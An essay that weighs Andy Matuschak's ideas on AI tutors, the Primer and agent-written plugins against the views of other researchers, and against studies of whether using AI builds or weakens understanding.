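Matuschak designed this to reconcile two schools of thought about education. Supporters of one want people to learn by taking part in real activities, while supporters of the other stress explanation, practice and the limits of memory. He thinks each side is right about what the other neglects. A trial would still have to show that the AI can judge what Sam needs to know, and that Sam can do the analysis without it.

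### Tutors and the Primer

Matuschak credits chatbot tutors with answering unusual questions well, if the learner can state them clearly, and with often getting people unstuck on routine tasks. But he compares the usual chatbot tutor to someone in a windowless room who sees only the scraps of paper passed under the door. A human tutor can sit beside him as he works, remember what confused him last week, and show him how a practitioner thinks. He also objects that chatbot tutors typically work from a list of what the learner ought to know, whereas he would hire a signal-processing tutor so that he could help create brain-computer interfaces.

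Better products can provide memory and a view of the learner's work. Who chooses the goal is a separate question, and it is the main subject of *Exorcising us of the Primer* (Matuschak, 2024). The Primer is an interactive book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* that raises a poor girl called Nell to power. Many educational technologists dream of building it. Matuschak once did too, and he still admires how it lets Nell learn by doing, responds to her curiosity and gives her confidence that she can learn anything.

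But nobody tells Nell what goals the Primer was built to serve. Its sponsor wanted to produce independent thinkers, yet Nell spends her childhood solving problems someone else has set, and Matuschak doesn't believe this could make her one. The book also keeps her in a fantasy world, away from other people and from any purpose beyond learning. Copying it by hiding lessons inside games is also difficult, because good game designers try dozens of ideas and keep the fun ones, and there is no reason to expect a fun idea for every abstract topic.

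Matuschak's alternative is an enabling environment, a setting that helps people work on their own projects and learn what those projects require as they go. It can still have plenty of structure. For example, the startup program Y Combinator gives founders talks, deadlines and office hours, which most find engaging because they help the companies the founders already care about.

Sam's system only partly passes this test. Sam chooses the goal, but the AI helps find the project, picks the textbook and suggests whom to meet, so it could steer Sam a good deal without giving orders. Matuschak's safeguards are that Sam gives permission, picks among the options and can correct the practice questions.

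### 2026: plugins that work together

After the Primer essay, Matuschak became more interested in malleable software, which users can reshape and combine to suit their work. His home page lists several later letters to his patrons on the subject, including the one on Realtalk. In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT in March, Matuschak (2026) made his fullest case for coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise software from instructions in ordinary language. He argued that they could help people escape two "accidental tyrannies". One is the app, which locks each useful feature inside a separate product. The other is the need to be a programmer to invent an interface.

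His main example comes from his own reading. He likes to read outdoors and talk about the book into a microphone. To mark a passage, he says "quote" and reads three or four of its words aloud, which is enough to identify almost any place in a book. At home he opens the transcript in Obsidian, a word processor that accepts plugins. One plugin finds each passage in the e-book and inserts the full quotation. Another links the transcript to the recording, so he can click on a word and hear himself say it.

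The plugins work together even though neither contains any code about the other. Each one declares what it wants, and the editor combines the declarations. For example, the transcript plugin declares that lines 5 to 18 should be in small type, the quote plugin declares that some of the characters should be yellow, and the editor does both. Edits work in a similar way:

1. The quote plugin describes the quotation it is going to insert.
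2. The editor passes this description through any plugins that have registered to check changes.
3. The transcript plugin detects an insertion inside a transcript, splits the transcript around it and records where the audio stops and restarts.

The transcript plugin already did this whenever Matuschak added a line of his own, so it needed no changes to handle quotations. When he plays the recording, the plugin skips the quotations. In Emacs, an older editor, a plugin can change the text directly with much less code, but plugins that edit the same passage can break one another.

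A coding agent alone doesn't give people this. Someone who wants a new kind of brush in Photoshop can't put it among the program's main tools, because Photoshop confines plugins to their own panels. She could ask an agent for a new painting program, but it would lack everything else she uses in Photoshop, and today's agents can't rebuild all of that on request. That is why Matuschak mostly saw non-programmers making dashboards, toys and scripts to connect other programs. Litt (2025) had announced a similar argument from the research lab Ink & Switch the previous June, in *New essay*.

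An editor that combines plugins isn't enough either, because the plugins are hard to write. Even Matuschak, an experienced programmer, had repeatedly given up on writing them for Obsidian. In the months before the talk, agents became good enough to write complex plugins without him supervising the code.

He also built a prototype for reading research papers on the same principle. It combines his own versions of features that were previously available only in other researchers' separate programs, such as colouring sentences by their role in the argument and marking citations the reader has already read. He said that readers are still like the people in Engelbart's experiment, who had to write with bricks strapped to their pencils.

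These demonstrations show that the features can be combined, but not that a filmmaker or composer could do the same, because their programs would first need an editor built like Obsidian's. Matuschak knew of no filmmakers or composers who were yet using agents to customise their main software.

### Who gets to invent

Matuschak thinks inventing a new interface takes imaginative design, deep knowledge of a field and skill at programming. Dan Bricklin, for example, invented the electronic spreadsheet while he was at Harvard Business School. Few people have all three abilities, and programming is the only one that can, without the other two, produce something that works. So most people who invent interfaces are programmers, even though Matuschak believes imagination and knowledge of the field are scarcer.

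Designers can ask programmers for help, but first they have to explain the idea. If it is really new, they may not understand it themselves until they have used a working version. Matuschak suggests that this happened to Ted Nelson, who spent fifty years writing about an alternative to the web. Nelson couldn't build it himself, and the parts that other people built were less impressive than he had promised.

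Matuschak's evidence that agents change this comes from two designers he worked with in 2025, both of whom could program a little. At the start of the year, the software they made with AI became unworkable after a couple of revisions. By the end, they were developing new interface ideas over several weeks. The group had put off building an unusual layout system because it looked like a big job, and one morning Matuschak found that a designer and a set of agents had made a working version overnight. A couple of times, he saw the point of an idea he hadn't understood before because of a prototype.

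In his November 2025 note, Matuschak wondered whether AI could help with a vague feeling that nobody can yet put into words, if using it requires clear instructions. The designers' experience suggests that it can, because they could try something, see what was wrong and try again.

Matuschak doesn't mind if the prototypes never become products. The designer Bas Ording worked out the iPhone's bouncy scrolling in rough prototypes, and none of that code shipped. Matuschak's sample, two talented designers working with an expert programmer, is small and favourable. He reports that they made more prototypes and enjoyed it, and he admires the results, but he can't yet say whether any of the prototypes will change how people think.

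Matuschak estimates that he builds perhaps ten times faster with agents, but says that working with them all day leaves his attention fragmented and that he is "never in flow". Nio Ono, one of the designers, described feeling "unleashed" and also living "in an eternal present. No memory, no plan." Matuschak and his collaborators have all caught themselves repeatedly prompting an agent to avoid thinking carefully about a problem. This is a serious failing for someone who aims to augment thought, because a person can end up producing more software while understanding less. He worries about this more than about the quality of the code, which he expects to keep improving.

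### Whether this fits his 2023 limits

Using a coding agent is different from making a more powerful one. Matuschak made a similar distinction in 2023, and in May 2024 he repeated that he wouldn't feel comfortable researching more powerful frontier models. Nothing in the MIT talk conflicts with that position.

In 2023 Matuschak thought a well-known designer could speed up AI by making it attractive to other people, yet in 2026 he told an audience at MIT that coding agents were "great news for invention". He kept his promise not to praise AI uncritically, since he described the drawbacks at length. He had also resolved to focus on the design and play down the AI. He did this fairly well in the first half of the talk, where he explained at length how plugins combine, but the second half was largely about what agents had done for his collaborators.

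Jobs are a harder test of his commitment, which covers systems he works on himself. A plugin for reading notes is unlikely to put anyone out of work. But in 2023 he asked what would happen if everyone behaved as he did. If every designer used agents in place of programmers, some programmers could lose work. In the talk he mentions the prediction that computer science students are in trouble, answers "Whatever", and returns to invention. He even hopes his own advantage as a designer who can program will disappear. In 2023 he had pointed out that he was able to feel this way because he was confident of finding something else to do, and had resolved to give more weight to people less fortunate than himself.

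Matuschak doesn't mention the 2023 commitments in the talk, and he does not appear to have published anything explaining how the two fit together. He could argue that better interfaces benefit society enough to justify the publicity. He could also say that his views have changed, as he predicted they would.

Another of Matuschak's 2023 resolutions was to notice and avoid acting from a craving to produce output or a fear of falling behind. Prompting an agent to escape a hard problem seems to be an example. He noticed himself doing this, but his answer in the talk was to endure the drawbacks "for the moment".

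## Where others in the field agree and disagree with him

In Matuschak's 2026 prototypes, people supply the ideas and AI writes the code. In 2017, Michael Nielsen and the designer Shan Carter had hoped that AI would supply some of the ideas too.

### Learning from what a model has learned

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) demonstrates a tool for altering typefaces. The tool relies on a neural network that James Wexler trained on more than 50,000 fonts. The network can draw a 4,096-pixel letter from 40 numbers. To make a control for boldness, Carter and Nielsen averaged these numbers across some bold fonts and subtracted the average for some ordinary ones. Adding a little of this difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

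When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar to keep the hole open, as professional type designers do to keep the letter legible. Thickening every stroke would fill the hole in. The network learned this rule from examples, without anyone programming it. Carter and Nielsen hoped people would absorb such controls as new units of thought, much as Photoshop users learn to think in layers. They called this "cognitive transformation" and contrasted it with outsourcing, in which a person asks a computer for an answer and takes it.

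Carter and Nielsen thank Matuschak and Bret Victor for conversations and feedback, but they don't cite any of Matuschak's work, and Victor's feedback was hostile. In *Is this the civilization we really want?* (2017), Victor asked whether their font tool gives its user the designers' principle or only a bolder font. He argued that an augmenting tool must leave people understanding their subject better. He borrowed Alan Kay's comparison between a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's muscles, and a car, which lets them wither. Victor also pointed out that fonts have meanings that aren't in their pixels. When he used Optima in a design at Apple, his boss told him the company wasn't an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics.

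The essay came out about two weeks later. Carter and Nielsen kept the sentence Victor had questioned but conceded that the principle is "merely implicit in the model" and that a better system would find it and show it to the user.

A later chess experiment comes closer to doing that. Lecture slides from Brown University's *Artificial Intelligence II*, part of a course on tools for thought, describe how Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program:

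1. AlphaZero represents each position as a list of numbers. The researchers took the numbers for positions it preferred, z⁺, and for those it rejected, z⁻.
2. They looked for the smallest vector v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. Each such vector is a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples, and whether the concept was missing from human games.
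4. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the surviving concepts.

Afterwards the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often on puzzles involving those concepts. This meets Victor's standard better than the font tool does, because the players had to find the moves themselves. But only four grandmasters took part, and practice with the puzzles could explain some of the improvement.

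Nielsen still thinks interfaces are the neglected part of AI. In Sina's interview *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (2025), he guessed that interfaces could keep improving for a century even if nobody built another model. He compared using today's systems to moving a chair three inches with a thousand-storey bulldozer. He also thought it "extremely probable" that developers would build AI that acts on its own, since so many people are working on it and there is money in it. Matuschak agrees about the interfaces, complaining that designers have crammed machine intelligence into chat windows that have barely changed since he was a teenager.

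### Software that people can see into

Victor's lab, Dynamicland, objects to more than AI's chat windows. Its unsigned *FAQ* says that present AI conflicts with the lab's values because people can't see how it works, it encourages them to talk to machines instead of one another, and it produces things that look real but aren't. The *FAQ* also says that the lab found, to its surprise, that the less the computer knows about what is going on, the more easily people can adapt the system. It calls generative tools the "most virulent form" of "outsourcing understanding", but says the lab might cautiously allow text recognition and speech transcription for peripheral jobs.

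By these standards, the transcription in Matuschak's outdoor reading setup might be tolerable. The plugins are harder to defend, since agents wrote them and he didn't supervise the code. He could answer that they help him understand his books. Matuschak wants people to understand the subject they are working on, while Dynamicland also wants them to understand the computer. Neither Victor's letter nor the FAQ mentions Matuschak.

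The research lab Ink & Switch is closer to him. In *Malleable software*, Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) describe a software team that tracked its work with index cards on a wall and kept adding new zones of cards as its methods changed. When the team moved to a web-based tracker, it had no way to represent one of the zones and dropped that part of its process. Litt and his colleagues want software to be as easy to rearrange as the wall. They think AI can't achieve this alone, and they compare giving people a coding assistant for today's closed apps to bringing a talented sous chef to a food court.

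They propose a "gentle slope", an idea from a 1990 paper by Allan MacLean and his collaborators, in which users need only a little more skill for each increase in power. A spreadsheet works this way, since a person can start by changing a number and end up writing formulas. They also want small tools that work on shared data, and communities that maintain software together. They wrote the essay in their own system, Patchwork, and when the draft was getting too long, one of them used AI to make a tool that counted the words in each section. It took a few minutes to make, and a co-author installed it from a link. Another tool they built, for tracking requests for feedback, got little use.

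Litt and colleagues build their argument on MacLean, Dynamicland and prototypes from their lab, Ink & Switch, and don't discuss Matuschak. But Matuschak draws on the lab's work. In his MIT talk, he lists Potluck, a prototype that adds calculations to plain text notes, among earlier systems that let users extend their software.

Ink & Switch wants malleable software mainly so that ordinary users can make small changes directly, without asking an AI. Matuschak wants it to give experts new interfaces, and he is content to let agents handle code that those experts will never read. An expert who needs an agent to fix her tools has less control than Ink & Switch wants for her, but more than she has now with Photoshop.

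The blogger wesleyac (2025) distrusts this wider community. His post *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* attacks a manifesto for AI-based personalised software. He doesn't name Matuschak, but he attributes the manifesto to the "malleable systems" and "digital gardening" people, who in his view invent a new name for their utopia every few years. He argues that bureaucracy made software rigid, so better technology won't fix it. He also thinks it is contradictory to promise people control through models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, because the companies that train them decide how they behave. He would rather adapt a robust, well-documented program to an unusual purpose than rely on a perfectly tailored one that nobody has ever used.

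The complaint about untested software matters less for Matuschak's prototypes, which only have to work well enough to try out an idea. The complaint about control applies fully, because he wants to free people from app makers but his method makes them depend on the companies that supply the agents.

### AI that argues back

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft in Cambridge, worries about how accepting whatever AI gives them affects people's thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), he says that office workers risk becoming "intellectual tourists" in their own work. In a survey he helped run, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, especially if they trusted AI more and themselves less.

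The prototype built by Sarkar's team has no chat box. In his demonstration, a fictional employee called Clara has to write a proposal about sustainable packaging. She reads the important parts of an industry report herself and builds an outline by hand, and the AI drafts text from the outline. As she works, the AI also shows her "provocations", short comments that raise a counterargument, a fallacy or an alternative. Clara can reject a provocation, and Sarkar thinks it has still worked if she understands her argument well enough to say why it doesn't apply.

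Sarkar doesn't cite Matuschak in the talk, but his character Clara has much in common with Sam, the learner in Matuschak's 2024 talk. Both read real documents with an AI that comments on them. Clara's colleagues gave her the job, though, whereas Sam chose a project out of fascination. Matuschak would probably regard Sam's choice of project as the more important part of the design. Provocations might still help Matuschak himself, who has not broken his habit of prompting agents so that he can avoid thinking.

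The evidence for Sarkar's remedy is weaker than that for the problem. He cites a study in which provocations increased the variety of people's results, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study supporting his claims about memory had not come out when he gave the talk.

### The case for automation

OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time of new dangers from the acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Matuschak had asked in 2023 for AGI to arrive more slowly.

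The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that tools which only help people will lose out to full automation. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that a vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, so human effort limits how many rooms get cleaned, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without people. They think the same holds for virtually every job, and that companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind.

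They add that nobody can choose otherwise for long. Inventors in different countries often make the same discovery at nearly the same time, as Charles Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process for smelting aluminium. Societies have given up nuclear power where good substitutes existed, but not nuclear weapons. They also welcome the outcome, since they expect it to bring medical cures and great abundance.

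The experience of Matuschak's designers partly supports them. Agents augmented the designers, but only by automating the programming.

The room-cleaning example works because the customer wants a clean room and doesn't care who cleans it, but a robot can't understand quantum computing for someone who wants to understand it herself. Barnett and colleagues can accept this and still be right about jobs. If they are, augmentation would survive mainly as education and as work people do for its own sake.

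Other writers dispute that full automation is inevitable. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies develop first. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) argues that imperfect automation is not a step toward perfect automation, any more than jumping halfway across a canyon is a step toward the other side. This is a warning about the period before full automation, and it doesn't show that full automation will fail.

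Chandar argues in *Learning is Augmentation* that steering AI towards helping workers is difficult because new models tend to improve at almost everything at once. A model that is better at assisting people may also be better at replacing them. He recommends investing in AI for learning, which should help people whether or not they lose their jobs. None of these writers on automation refers to Matuschak in making the argument.

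### Is the partnership temporary?

Licklider expected people and computers to work together only for an interim period. Figures that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) suggest how fast the division of work is changing. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

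Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, so people were still deciding what was worth doing. The figures are also weak evidence about projects that last for months.

Mathematics gives a stronger example. When OpenAI described GPT-5's early contributions to science, it said that expert oversight "remains essential". The company has since announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity. Researchers had also widely assumed that the time a computer needs to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. An Anthropic model produced a proof that it can grow more slowly. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams present a version they simplified and strengthened, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992.

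This nearly reverses Licklider's division of work, since the machine made the discovery, which was the hardest step, and people then improved the explanation.

A fair test would be to give the same open problems to AI alone and to experts working with the same AI, and to repeat this with each new generation of models. If the experts stopped improving the results, the partnership would no longer be useful in that field, at least for getting answers. This wouldn't settle Matuschak's case of the composer who finds out what she wants by writing. To test that, researchers could let composers work through drafts of some pieces and have an AI that knows their taste finish others. If the composers later judged that the AI-finished pieces matched what they wanted equally well, his boundary would look temporary too.

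### Does using AI build or weaken understanding?

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had their textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a version of the chatbot with hints prepared by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

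| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot helped students finish exercises, but they learned less than students with textbooks. The hints prevented this harm, but the students who received them learned no more than the textbook group, despite doing much better in practice. The models are now old, and the exam couldn't measure what students remembered months later.

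More recent trials have had similar results. Sarkar cites a randomised experiment in secondary schools by Kreijkes and colleagues (2025), in which students who used only a language model understood and remembered less of a text than those who took notes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than people who had it write the code.

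This is a warning for anyone who uses agents to learn programming. But Matuschak's designers were using agents to develop interfaces, and none of these trials measured whether people who do that understand their own ideas better or worse.

Experts face the same problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still allows authors to use AI but now requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions. The increase shows how much easier it has become to produce papers, but the videos will better indicate how many authors understand them.

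To settle the matter, a trial would need to compare an ordinary assistant, Sarkar's provocations, a system like Sam's and no AI. Several months later, it would test participants working alone on problems they hadn't seen. If the Sam group did better than the group without AI, Matuschak would have evidence that his design builds understanding. If the Sam group only matched the group without AI, as the Turkish students with hints did, the result would suggest that good design can prevent harm, which is much less than he hopes for.

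### What limits progress now?

Matuschak thinks inventing interfaces depends on imagination and knowledge of a field. A common reply is that the market rewards familiar designs. He answers that hobbyists and academics who don't care about the market also produce underwhelming work, and he blames a culture made up almost entirely of programmers. He suggests that university programmes in interface design should look more like art schools with technical electives.

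Some scientists report a different shortage, that of capacity to test hypotheses. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

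Both claims can be true. A scientist may have a hundred untested hypotheses, none of them very imaginative, and the survey didn't measure how good the ideas were. It also relied on scientists' own estimates.

But the survey suggests that Matuschak's field may start building prototypes faster than it can test them. Agents have made prototypes quick to build, but finding out whether one changes how people think takes as long as ever. With Quantum Country, learning even what readers remembered took months of reviews.

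An experiment could give every team the same coding agents, then give some teams an extra designer or an expert in the field and others the same amount of money for user testing. A year later, researchers would check which teams' tools people still used for serious work. If the extra designers and experts made more difference, Matuschak would be right about what is scarce. If the testing did, his field would have the same bottleneck as the scientists.
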